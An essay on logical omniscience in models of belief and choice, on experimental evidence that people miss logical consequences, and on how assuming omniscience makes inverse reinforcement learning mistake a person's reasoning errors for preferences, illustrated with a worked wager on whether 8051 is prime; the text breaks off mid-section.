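# Logical omniscience and the inference of human preferences

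## What logical omniscience means and where models of choice assume it

A person can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing whether 8051 is prime. The rules imply that it isn't, since 8051 is 83 times 97, but most people would have to try some divisors to find out. A logically omniscient agent would not, because it believes every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it believes. People are not logically omniscient, but philosophers who model belief and economists who model choice usually describe them as if they were. So do many machine learning researchers who want a program to work out what people want from what they do.

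Assuming logical omniscience can do practical harm when a program infers people's preferences from their choices. If someone chooses badly because she miscalculated, and the program's model of her doesn't allow for miscalculation, the program is likely to attribute the choice to her preferences instead.

### Possible worlds and Hintikka's rule

The usual model of belief starts from possible worlds. A possible world is a complete, logically consistent way things could be, so every sentence is either true or false in it, and none is both. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and in the standard model it is the set of possible worlds where the sentence is true. For example, "It is raining in Lisbon" expresses the set of worlds where it is raining there.

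In 1962 the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka defined belief in terms of possible worlds. As Skipper and Bjerring state his rule in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, a person believes a claim if and only if it is true at every world compatible with what she believes. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the idea with a job interview. Alice and Bob may each be on time or late, which makes four worlds. Ten minutes before the interview, Bob has reached his station, a ten-minute walk away, so he knows he will be on time, but he has no news of Alice. Two worlds remain open for him, one with Alice on time and one with Alice late. "Bob will be on time" is true in both, so he believes it. "Alice will be on time" is true in only one, so he believes neither that claim nor its negation.

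Write D for the set of worlds compatible with a person's beliefs and |A| for the set of worlds where A is true. The rule is then:

She believes A if and only if D ⊆ |A|.

Logical omniscience follows in a few steps.

1. A logical truth is true at every possible world, so it is true at every world in D, whatever D happens to contain. She believes all logical truths.
2. Suppose she believes A, and A entails B. Entailment means that every A-world is a B-world, so D ⊆ |A| ⊆ |B|, and she believes B. This is closure under entailment.
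3. Suppose A and B are logically equivalent. Then |A| = |B|, and she believes both or neither. This is closure under equivalence.

The model also combines her separate beliefs. If D lies inside both |A| and |B|, it lies inside their overlap, so she believes "A and B" and everything that follows from the two together. This is why, in the model, believing each rule of arithmetic is enough for her to believe the correct factorization of 8051.

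The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) lists a further condition, that nobody believes both a claim and its negation. This holds only if D contains at least one world. If someone has confused two dates and her beliefs conflict as a result, D is empty. Every claim is trivially true throughout an empty set, so the rule implies that she believes everything, including that Paris is in Peru. Changing the details of the model does not help much. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues consider a family of models, some requiring that whatever a person knows is true and some that she knows what she knows. In all of them, she knows every valid formula and everything that follows from what she knows.

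Closure under equivalence is the weaker of the two closure principles, and it follows from treating propositions as sets of worlds. If two sentences express the same set of worlds, they express the same proposition, so no rule about belief, Hintikka's or anyone else's, can allow someone to believe one and not the other. Closure under entailment needs Hintikka's rule as well. Still, it is hard to give up only the stronger principle while keeping propositions as sets of worlds. If A entails B, then A is equivalent to "A and B", so someone who believes A also believes "A and B". If believing a conjunction brings belief in its parts, she therefore believes B. To avoid this result, one would have to deny that a person who believes "it is cold and wet" believes that it is wet, which seems hard to accept.

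The model also has trouble representing learning. A person in the model learns something by ruling out worlds, but the claim that 8051 is 83 times 97 is true at every world, so learning it rules out none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Fermat's Last Theorem. Its proof was big news to mathematicians, yet the theorem rules out no worlds, just like "If Rome is in Italy, Rome is in Italy".

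We can also read the rule more charitably, as a description of what a person's beliefs commit her to, whether or not she has noticed. The closure principles seem more plausible on that reading, but it gives no account of belief itself. That is a serious gap for anyone trying to explain what a person did, because she acted on what she had worked out.

### Probability and expected utility

One might think that the trouble lies in treating belief as all or nothing. It does not. Many philosophers and statisticians describe a person's beliefs by credences, degrees of confidence between 0 and 1, and hold that rational credences obey the axioms of probability. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, states the axioms in a form that shows where logic comes in:

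- P(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth.
- P(A) ≥ 0 for every A.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B are logically exclusive.

Suppose that A entails B. Then A and not-B exclude each other, so P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A or not-B), which cannot exceed 1. Since P(not-B) = 1 − P(B), P(A) ≤ P(B). Confidence in B must therefore be at least as high as confidence in A, however long the proof that A entails B. If A and B are equivalent, the inequality runs both ways and P(A) = P(B). Dogramaci's example is three statements in set theory, the Axiom of Choice, the Well-Ordering Theorem and Zorn's lemma, which mathematicians eventually proved equivalent given the other usual axioms. By this standard, anyone who was a little more confident of one than of another before the proofs had irrational credences.

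Strictly speaking, the first axiom covers truths of logic, and the factors of 8051 are a matter of mathematics, but the difference matters little. Someone certain of the rules of arithmetic must be certain of what follows from them, and so must give probability 0 to 8051 being prime. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* states the standard assumption more broadly, as credence 1 in all necessary truths. Learning that 8051 is composite could not change that person's probabilities either, because the standard rule for learning E replaces P(A) with P(A and E)/P(E), which equals P(A) when P(E) is already 1.

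In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, Hacking (2012) considers a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, she would have to compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize.

The bet brings us from belief to choice. In expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of rational choice, the value of an option is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the two best-known versions. The statistician Leonard Savage treated an act f as a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world:

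U(f) = Σᵢ P(sᵢ) · u(f(sᵢ))

Here the sᵢ are the states, P(sᵢ) is the person's credence in each, and u measures how much she wants each outcome. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey instead gave values to propositions, acts included:

Des(A) = Σᵢ P(Aᵢ | A) · Des(Aᵢ)

The Aᵢ are the different ways in which A could come true, no two of them compatible, and Des is short for desirability.

Neither formula takes account of how an act or proposition is described. If two descriptions of an act yield the same outcome in every state, they pick out the same function, so U assigns them a single value. Des likewise assigns a single value to sentences true at the same worlds, because they express the same proposition. For example, a ticket might pay $10 if 8051 is composite and nothing otherwise. There is no state in which 8051 is prime, so Savage's theory treats the ticket as identical to $10. A person who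 is 80 per cent sure that the number is composite, and so values the ticket at $8, will sensibly take $9 in cash instead, but the theory has to represent her as preferring $9 to $10.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, use "invariance" to mean the principle that redescribing a decision should not change the preference, and they count it among the foundations of rational choice theory. A framing effect violates this principle, because a judgement or choice changes when equivalent options are described differently. A job applicant may be more hopeful if told she has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding than if told she has a 60 per cent chance of failing. That equivalence is easy to see, unlike the one in the ticket example. Sarah Fisher, of University College London, complains that people who apply the principle have paid too little attention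 to whether and when the chooser recognises two descriptions as equivalent, which a logically omniscient chooser always would.

### Extensional, intensional, hyperintensional

Writers on framing sometimes call the same principle "extensionality". For example, Bourgeois-Gironde's *Framing Effects as Violations of Extensionality* takes the term from logic and uses it for the principle that replacing a sentence with a logically equivalent one doesn't change the truth of the larger sentence containing it. Many philosophers use the word more narrowly and distinguish three grades of sensitivity.

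A context is *extensional* if the truth of the whole sentence depends only on whether the claim placed in it is true. "It is not the case that …" is extensional because filling the gap with any false sentence makes the whole sentence true.

In an *intensional* context, the truth of the whole sentence depends on the worlds where the embedded claim is true. "Necessarily …" is the usual example. "Snow is white" and "2 + 2 = 4" are both true, but only the second is true at all worlds, so "necessarily, 2 + 2 = 4" is true and "necessarily, snow is white" is false. Replacing a claim with another that is true at exactly the same worlds never changes whether the whole sentence is true.

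A *hyperintensional* context can distinguish between sentences that are true at exactly the same possible worlds. Belief seems to be such a context, since a person may believe that 2 + 2 = 4 without believing that 8051 = 83 × 97, although both are true at every world. The philosopher M. J. Cresswell introduced the term in 1975 for contexts that distinguish between logically equivalent sentences, and it now usually covers any context that distinguishes between necessarily equivalent ones.

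In these terms, Hintikka's rule makes belief intensional, and Savage and Jeffrey do the same for preference. Logicians have since built models that draw finer distinctions, some by adding worlds where logic fails.

### Inferring what a person wants

A reward function assigns numbers to outcomes or states and is meant to represent what an agent wants. Economists would call it a utility function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, reversing the usual task of finding good behaviour for a given reward function. This requires an assumption about the planner, the procedure that turns a person's reward function and beliefs into behaviour.

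Nobody behaves optimally all the time, so researchers commonly assume Boltzmann choice, also called softmax. Better options are chosen exponentially more often, with a parameter for how reliably. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, build on this rule. Written out in full, the probability of taking action a in state s is:

P(a | s) = exp(α · EU(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(α · EU(s, b))

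The sum runs over all available actions b. EU(s, a) is the expected utility of the action, counting its immediate reward and the rewards the person can expect from later choices. At α = 0 she picks at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always picking the best action. With two options whose expected utilities differ by 1, she takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time at α = 1 and 95 per cent at α = 3.

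The formula allows for human error in choosing between options, but not in working out what they are worth. In the ticket example, if utility is counted in dollars and α = 1, then under the formula she takes $9 over the ticket about 27 per cent of the time. She also takes $9 over a plain $10 at the same rate, because the ticket and the $10 have the same expected utility. Real people would find the choice involving the ticket much harder.

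Evans and colleagues model much more than noise. The people in their model can have false beliefs, such as that a closed noodle shop is open, and can be short-sighted, so that a nearby doughnut shop tempts them off the path to a vegetarian café. Some also mispredict their own future choices. But their beliefs are still probability distributions over states of the world, updated by Bayes' rule, and their expected utilities follow exactly from these beliefs. The model therefore lets people be ignorant of a fact about the noodle shop, but not know all the relevant facts and overlook what they imply.

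So far logical omniscience has been an assumption about the person under observation. It enters in a second place as well, in the reasoning of whoever is doing the modelling, who is usually a program. Let θ be a full hypothesis about the person, with her reward function, her beliefs, her short-sightedness and her noise. The modeller, having seen her actions, applies Bayes' rule:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

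θ includes the person's credences, but the P in the formula is the modeller's own. To use the formula, the modeller must know P(actions | θ), the probability that a person exactly like θ would act that way. This probability follows from θ, but somebody has to compute it. Evans and colleagues could do so, at least on a discrete grid of hypotheses, because the people in their model walk around a small map with a few restaurants. Nobody can do the same for chess, because a program that cannot find the best move in a position also cannot calculate exactly how often a nearly perfect player would make the move it has just observed.

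The assumption about the person and the assumption about the modeller are independent. A modeller with unlimited computing power could still describe a person who overlooks things. A chess student does the reverse when she cannot see the point of a grandmaster's move and concludes that it must be the best one available. Her own reasoning is limited, but she models the grandmaster's as unlimited. Dropping the assumption about the person requires a theory of how people reason and where they stop. To drop it for the modeller, we need a way to handle logical uncertainty, which means putting sensible probabilities on claims that logic or computation already settles but the modeller has not yet worked out.

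## Evidence that people are not logically omniscient

A person can miss a consequence of her beliefs for several reasons. Working it out may take more steps than she has time for. She may lack a concept that the conclusion uses. She may know everything she needs but not be thinking about it, or she may fail to put two beliefs together or to work out what follows from a supposition. More time would help someone in the middle of a long calculation, but not someone who lacks a concept, so a model that suits one may be useless for the other. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four ways of avoiding the assumption of logical omniscience and complain that researchers have largely ignored how to choose among them.

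### Computation

Propositional logic is the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". A formula is valid if it is true under every assignment of truth and falsity to its basic sentences. A formula with n basic sentences has 2ⁿ assignments to check. That is 32 for five sentences, about 10¹⁵ for fifty, and about 10⁹⁰ for three hundred, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

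There could be a quicker test than going through every assignment. Complexity theorists study how quick the best test can be, and they sort yes-or-no problems into classes:

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input.
- NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is satisfiability, the question whether any assignment makes a formula true. The assignment itself is the proof.
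- coNP contains the problems where every "no" has such a proof. Validity is one of them, because a single assignment that makes the formula false settles the matter.

In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Stephen Cook showed that a fast test for validity would give us a fast test for every problem in NP. He starts with a machine that checks proofs for some NP problem, and writes a formula describing the machine's run. The basic sentences state which symbol is on each square of the tape at each step, what state the machine is in and where its head is. The formula combines them to say that the machine starts with the given input, follows its rules and ends by accepting. It is satisfiable if and only if some proof would make the machine accept, so its negation is valid if and only if the answer to the original problem is no. The same translation turns every problem in coNP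 into a question about validity. Validity is itself in coNP, so it is coNP-complete.

Neither Cook nor anyone since has proved that a fast test is impossible. Such a test exists only if P = NP. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, P ≠ NP is widely believed, but a proof is beyond current techniques. Guessing proofs instead of searching for them would probably not help either. Cook and Reckhow showed in 1979 that some proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all valid formulas if and only if NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt.

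First-order logic adds "every" and "some", and here the obstacle has been proven. Gödel showed that every valid first-order formula has a proof, so a program that works through all possible proofs will eventually find it. If the formula is not valid, the program may search for ever. Church and Turing proved in 1936 that first-order validity is undecidable, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. For any computer program, we can construct a first-order formula that is valid if and only if the program eventually halts. A procedure for deciding validity would therefore let us determine which programs halt, and Turing had shown that no procedure can do that. Cook notes that no computable function of a formula's length limits the number of steps the search may take, so we cannot set a deadline for it.

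A reasoner could believe every logical truth by believing everything, so suppose it must also withhold belief from formulas that are not valid. If it can compute only what a computer program can, it cannot do this for all of first-order logic, however much speed or memory it has. It could do this for propositional logic in principle, but that might take an impractical amount of computation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), defends the assumption that no physical device can solve the hardest problems in NP in polynomial time. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, since it covers quantum computers and anything else that physics allows. He sees no reason to exempt people, who could presumably factor enormous numbers if they could solve such problems efficiently.

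These theorems concern the worst case as formulas grow without limit, so they do not imply that any particular formula is hard. Aaronson gives the example of chess on an eight-by-eight board, where perfect play takes some fixed number of steps, perhaps 10⁶⁰. Any fixed number counts as polynomial, so strictly speaking, complexity theory does not explain why someone who knows the rules can't play perfectly. He replies that such large constants are rare enough for results about long inputs to be a good guide until shown otherwise.

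The theorems also don't show that typical formulas are hard. A rule of thumb might settle most of the cases people meet, although nearly all complexity theorists believe that some NP problems are hard on average too, and modern cryptography relies on this. Some restricted forms of logic are much easier. For example, there are polynomial-time tests for formulas built from rules like "if p and q, then r", and many everyday rules have this form. Difficulty also depends on the method. Most people see at once that 1,001 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only 1,000 holes. Proving this by resolution, the method behind many automated theorem provers, takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of holes, while other standard proof systems have proofs of polynomial length.

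So we need experiments to find out whether people run into these limits on small problems. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, showed people a row of light bulbs with three switches under each. A bulb lit up if at least one of its switches was set the right way. Five variables controlled the switches, and flipping one variable changed switches under several bulbs at once. People had up to 110 seconds to say whether all the bulbs could be on together. This is a satisfiability problem with only 32 possible settings. Answering "no" correctly means recognising that a formula is false under every assignment, and hence that its negation is a logical truth.

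People were right 87 per cent of the time in the light-bulb task, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers had chosen the problem size and time limit to produce about 85 per cent accuracy, so the 87 per cent figure means little in itself. But people spent longer on the instances that are also hard on average for computer algorithms, and still got more of them wrong. Franco and colleagues also found lower accuracy on hard instances in a route-planning task and a knapsack-packing task. People used an average of about 60 of the 110 seconds in the light-bulb task, so the time limit is unlikely to explain every error.

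Whether someone needs a long calculation can also depend on how we ask the question. If asked whether 43 × 37 = 1591, many people can multiply and say yes. If asked for the prime factors of 1591, most of them would be stuck, although the answer contains the same information. The example comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, and Aaronson attributes the difference to people knowing a quick method for multiplying but not for factoring.

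### Missing concepts

William III, King of England from 1689 to 1702, believed that England could avoid war. If England avoids war, it avoids nuclear war. If beliefs are closed under entailment, then William believed that England could avoid nuclear war.

Berto and Özgün (2023), in *The Logic of Framing Effects*, adapt this example from Stalnaker too. They deny that William had the belief, because he had no idea what a nuclear weapon was. The inference takes only one step, so limited computing power doesn't explain why he lacked the belief. He could have thought about war for the rest of his life without reaching the conclusion. Someone would have had to explain nuclear weapons to him, and that might well have changed some of his other beliefs.

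It seems that William would have agreed at once if someone had given him the concept, so one might say that he believed it implicitly. But this describes what he would have believed after a lesson in physics. The argument also works less well when the concept has consequences that would not be obvious to someone who has it. Someone who has never heard of quarks does not believe that baryons are particles with an odd number of valence quarks, even though this is true by definition.

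However, people's behaviour does not always show that they lack a concept. Aaronson points out that a typical four-year-old would not understand the statement that addition is commutative, but still wouldn't try to make a stack of books taller by changing their order. An observer who saw only the stack could not tell this child from one who understood the statement.

### Beliefs that stay inactive

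Physicians know that a patient with a 90 per cent chance of surviving an operation has a 10 per cent chance of dying, and they easily understand both descriptions. Yet *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (McNeil, Pauker and colleagues, 1982) found that the choice of description affected physicians' decisions.

In the study, 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with various chronic conditions imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through it, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five years, while for radiation the numbers are 100, 77 and 22. Others read the same outcomes stated as deaths, for example that 10 people die during or soon after surgery and nobody dies during radiation. Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that 84 per cent of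 the physicians chose surgery after reading about survival and 50 per cent after reading about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman report in the paper on framing already mentioned that, across all three groups, 18 per cent of the 247 people who read about survival chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent of the 336 who read about deaths.

Berto and Özgün explain such cases by the difference between working memory, which holds the few things a person is thinking about now, and long-term memory, which holds the rest of what she believes. A sentence about survival may not make her think about death, as a sentence about mortality does, even though she has the concept of mortality and knows how the two rates are related. On this account, the physicians had the belief about mortality, but it was inactive when they chose. Berto and Özgün go on to develop a formal logic for such cases.

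In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known framing experiment, published in 1981, people chose between two programmes for fighting an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, 200 people will be saved under the first programme, while the second offers a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will. Of 152 people, 72 per cent chose the certain option. In the other version, 400 people will die under the first programme, while the second offers a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Only 22 per cent of 155 people chose the certain option in this version, although the outcomes appear to be the same.

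Each participant read only one version, so nobody gave contradictory answers. But the share choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points from one version to the other, so if the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently after reading the other version.

Later studies have also found the effect, though a smaller one. Fisher (2020), in *Framing Effects and Context in Language Comprehension*, notes that the majority does not always change sides in later studies, but surveys of the literature report a very robust shift towards the certain option when the wording is positive. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a clear effect about half as large as the original.

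It is less clear that limited working memory is the cause. If people overlook deaths because they cannot keep both descriptions in mind, those with more working memory might be less affected. An earlier and much smaller study found that they were more affected. *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect* (Bogdanov, Corbin and colleagues, 2023) tested 425 North Americans and found no association, with the data 3 to 10 times more likely if there was none than if there was one. This is evidence against any simple explanation in which people just run out of working memory. It does not refute the explanation in terms of inactive beliefs, because a person may have plenty of working memory and still have no reason to think of the deaths.

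### Failing to combine or suppose

In other experiments people have all the information in front of them, know what every word means and need only a step or two of reasoning.

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known task of this kind in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. To see that the 7 matters, you have to suppose that there is a vowel on its back and notice that this would break the rule. Johnson-Laird and Wason (1970), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Insight into a Reasoning Task*, pooled results from 128 people. Five chose the right pair, and 59 made the most common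 choice, the vowel and the even number.

In the conjunction fallacy, people judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable under the usual axioms of probability.

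*Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (2014), by the economists Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa, isolates the difficulty of reasoning about a hypothetical event. Each subject votes on the colour of a hidden ball together with two computers, and earns money if the majority is right. The computers have information about the ball, and the subject knows their voting rule. Her vote changes the result only when the computers disagree, so she should work out what colour the ball would probably be if they disagreed. For example, if both computers always vote red when the ball is red, but sometimes vote red when it is blue, they can disagree only if the ball is blue. She should therefore vote blue, even if she thinks the ball is probably red.

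Between 50 and 80 per cent of subjects failed to vote in the best way, depending on how much feedback they received. Esponda and Vespa then compared this with a version in which subjects saw the computers' votes before casting their own. Subjects were much better at drawing the conclusion from a disagreement they had seen than from one they had to imagine. The inference from disagreement to colour is the same in both versions, so it cannot have been too hard for them, and their difficulty was in imagining the disagreement.

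### Do people read the descriptions differently?

The subjects in these experiments may have reasoned well from what they took the sentences to mean. Fisher argues that the wordings in framing experiments may differ in meaning or lead a sensible listener to different conclusions. "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, and many listeners may take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second. A doctor who chooses to talk about deaths may also be hinting that the death rate is higher than one would expect.

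If this is what happens, framing effects are not evidence against logical omniscience. A logically omniscient patient could learn something from whether the doctor mentions deaths or survival, because these happen in different possible worlds.

The evidence on the disease problem is mixed. *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (Mandel, 2014) found no framing effect when the options stated that exactly 200 people would be saved or exactly 400 would die. *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (Chick, Reyna and Corbin, 2016) still found one after removing the ambiguity in the wording. The study of working memory does not settle the matter, because Bogdanov and colleagues report that two theories specifically predicted their result. One is that people draw inferences from the wording, and the other is that they act on a quick intuitive response unless slower reasoning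 corrects it. It therefore seems reasonable to treat part of the effect, but not necessarily all of it, as a response to information.

The objection is much weaker for the other experiments. Some people may read the rule about the cards as saying that a card has a vowel if and only if it has an even number. They should then turn over all four cards, since any of them could break the rule. Turning over just the vowel and the even number, as nearly half of the subjects did, is wrong on both readings. People might also take "bank teller" in the Linda problem to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. But when Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", more than half of the subjects still ranked the conjunction higher. It is hard to see what unstated meaning subjects could have read into the light bulbs.

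### Competence and slips

Another objection, from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), is that people may be competent reasoners who slip up when a psychologist gives them an unfamiliar puzzle. Fluent speakers likewise make grammatical mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and we do not conclude that they don't know the grammar.

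Whether people reason correctly can depend on how a problem is presented. In Wason's selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule, usually one about letters and numbers. Griggs and Cox (1982), in *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task*, instead used the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Of 40 students, 29 picked the right cards, the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, while none of the 40 picked the right cards with letters and numbers. The conjunction fallacy also depends on the format. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent gave the second group the higher figure, even though it is part of the first. When the question was how many men out of 100 belonged to each group, only 25 per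 cent did so.

People can make these inferences in favourable conditions, but someone who could have drawn a conclusion and didn't still lacks the belief. Even if these mistakes are slips, they are not random. In Wason's task, far more people chose the vowel and the even number than any other combination, and errors about Linda overwhelmingly favoured the description that sounded like her.

Some mistakes also persist after help that should correct a slip. When Tversky and Kahneman showed students an argument for each answer about Linda, 65 per cent found the argument for the wrong answer more convincing. In Esponda and Vespa's experiment, many subjects kept voting badly after practice and hints. When the obstacle is computation, people's competence itself is limited. Even someone who never slipped could not factor a typical 300-digit number by hand in her lifetime.

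## How the assumption distorts an inferred reward function

### A wager on 8051

Suppose a woman can choose between option A, which pays $100 if 8051 is composite, and option B, which pays $60 for certain. She has no calculator and not much time, so she thinks 8051 is as likely to be prime as composite. That makes A worth $50 to her, and she picks B. The next day she gets the same offer, still hasn't found the factors, and picks B again.

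A program that has the factorization 8051 = 83 × 97 is inferring her reward function. If it assumes that she is logically omniscient, it treats her as certain that A pays $100, and it has to explain why she settled for $60. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain this choice, because someone who is certain to win faces no risk. The program needs a hypothesis in which she values $100 won in a wager less than $100 simply received.

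Let it consider two hypotheses, with utility in units of $100. The "plain money" hypothesis is that she cares only about the amount, so $100 is worth 1 and $60 is worth 0.6. The "dislike" hypothesis is that she values money in the same way but dislikes wagers, so that any option worded as a wager loses 0.8, whether she wins or not. This is an odd taste, and the program gives it a prior probability of only 0.01, leaving 0.99 for plain money. The program also assumes Boltzmann choice with the parameter set to 10. With two options, the formula reduces to:

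P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(10 · (EU(A) − EU(B))))

If the program assumes logical omniscience, she is certain to win with A, and the calculation runs as follows.

| | Plain money | Dislike |
|---|---|---|
| EU(A) | 1 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| EU(B) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| P(B) | 1/(1 + e⁴) ≈ 0.0180 | 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.9820 |
| P(B twice) | 0.0180² ≈ 0.000323 | 0.9820² ≈ 0.9644 |
| Prior × P(B twice) | 0.99 × 0.000323 ≈ 0.00032 | 0.01 × 0.9644 ≈ 0.00964 |
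| Posterior | 0.00032/0.00996 ≈ 0.03 | 0.00964/0.00996 ≈ 0.97 |

After two choices, the program assigns a probability of about 97 per cent to her disliking wagers. Now suppose the program assumes that her credence in "8051 is composite" is 0.5, with everything else unchanged.

| | Plain money | Dislike |
|---|---|---|
| EU(A) | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 |
| EU(B) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| P(B) | 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.7311 | 1/(1 + e⁻⁹) ≈ 0.9999 |
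| P(B twice) | 0.7311² ≈ 0.5344 | 0.9999² ≈ 0.9998 |
| Prior × P(B twice) | 0.99 × 0.5344 ≈ 0.5291 | 0.01 × 0.9998 ≈ 0.0100 |
| Posterior | 0.5291/0.5391 ≈ 0.98 | 0.0100/0.5391 ≈ 0.02 |

The program now assigns a probability of about 98 per cent to the hypothesis that she just values money. It still treats 8051 as composite, and the only change is that it no longer assumes she knows this.

The difference would matter if the program later made decisions for her. Suppose someone offers her a free coin toss that pays $100 on heads. Under the dislike hypothesis, the toss is worth 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the program would turn it down and even pay up to $30 to avoid it.

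The credence of 0.5 is also an assumption and could be wrong. If she had factored 8051 and disliked wagers, the program would still assign 98 per cent probability to plain money after two choices. To do better, it needs evidence about what she has worked out.

### Why the noise term does not help

Boltzmann choice allows for some mistakes. Under the plain money hypothesis, an omniscient chooser picks B by mistake 1.8 per cent of the time. But the formula always makes the better option more likely, whereas the woman in the example would pick B about 73 per cent of the time because she has misjudged what A is worth.

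More data therefore makes the inference worse. For the program that assumes omniscience, each choice of B multiplies the odds in favour of dislike by e⁴, or about 55, and each choice of A divides them by the same amount. After one choice of B, the program still assigns plain money a probability of about 64 per cent. After 100 choices, with about 73 Bs and 27 As, the odds in favour of dislike would have grown by a factor of e¹⁸⁴.

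The program could assume a less reliable chooser, but this would only delay the mistake. With the parameter at 1 instead of 10, each B multiplies the odds by only about 1.5, and it takes twelve Bs in a row to make dislike the likelier hypothesis. Under the plain-money hypothesis, she picks A more than half the time at any positive value of the parameter and exactly half the time at zero, so no value gives 73 per cent for B. The dislike hypothesis gives exactly that figure when the parameter is 2.5, so a program that also estimated the parameter would fit her choices perfectly and infer the wrong reward function.

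We can also keep the parameter at 10 and let the program estimate how much she dislikes wagers. Given enough choices, the estimate will settle at 0.5, or $50, which is the amount by which she undervalues A, so her arithmetic error becomes part of her inferred reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that when people don't choose as the model assumes, the reward function it implies is still well defined but need not be their own.

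*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) tries to infer what someone wants while she is still learning how to get it. It similarly objects that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to estimate the values of her actions perfectly.

Different choices could expose the error. If she is offered a choice between $60 for certain and $100 if 8052 is even, she will nearly always take the wager, which the dislike hypothesis makes very unlikely. But if the program keeps assuming omniscience, it must infer that she dislikes wagers about factors and doesn't mind wagers about evenness. It will need a further exception for every kind of problem she finds hard. The essay *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* compares such additions to epicycles. It describes a person who would refuse heroin if asked, would ask for more after being given some, and could be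 led to either answer by the wording of the question. A program that assumes this person knows their own reward function must find one that justifies all these responses, and will probably mistake some biases for preferences.

Errors caused by misjudging a person's beliefs can also fade with time. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), a simulated learner tries four options to find out which pays best. An observer tries to infer the payoffs from the learner's choices, but is wrong about how uncertain the learner was at the start. The observer's errors are largest early on and generally shrink over the 2,000 rounds, as the learner's choices come to depend more on what it has seen than on its initial beliefs. But the woman choosing between A and B sees nothing that bears on whether 8051 is composite. If someone had told her after her first choice that A would have paid out, she would have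 picked A the next day, and the program would have had fewer choices of B to explain.

### Which wrong models are harmless

A model of human behaviour is misspecified if people do not choose in the way it assumes. Every such model is misspecified to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention attempts to make the models more realistic, for example by allowing for attitudes to risk or the way people discount the future, but they think some error will always remain. In practice, it therefore matters how much error an inference can tolerate.

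Skalse and Abate gave their first answer two years earlier, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They suppose that an observer has unlimited data and so knows a person's policy, the probability that she takes each action in each state. The observer looks for a reward function that would produce this policy if its model of her were right. Skalse and Abate ask when that reward function will be close enough to her real one, by two standards. The weaker standard requires that the same policies be optimal under both reward functions. The stronger requires that both rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the best policy turns out to be unavailable.

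When an observer assumes Boltzmann choice, the inference is guaranteed to meet the weaker standard if and only if the person takes the best actions more often than any others in every state, and takes every action at least occasionally. How she distributes her mistakes among the other actions makes no difference. In the wager, the best action is A, because 8051 is composite, and she takes it 27 per cent of the time, so the guarantee fails.

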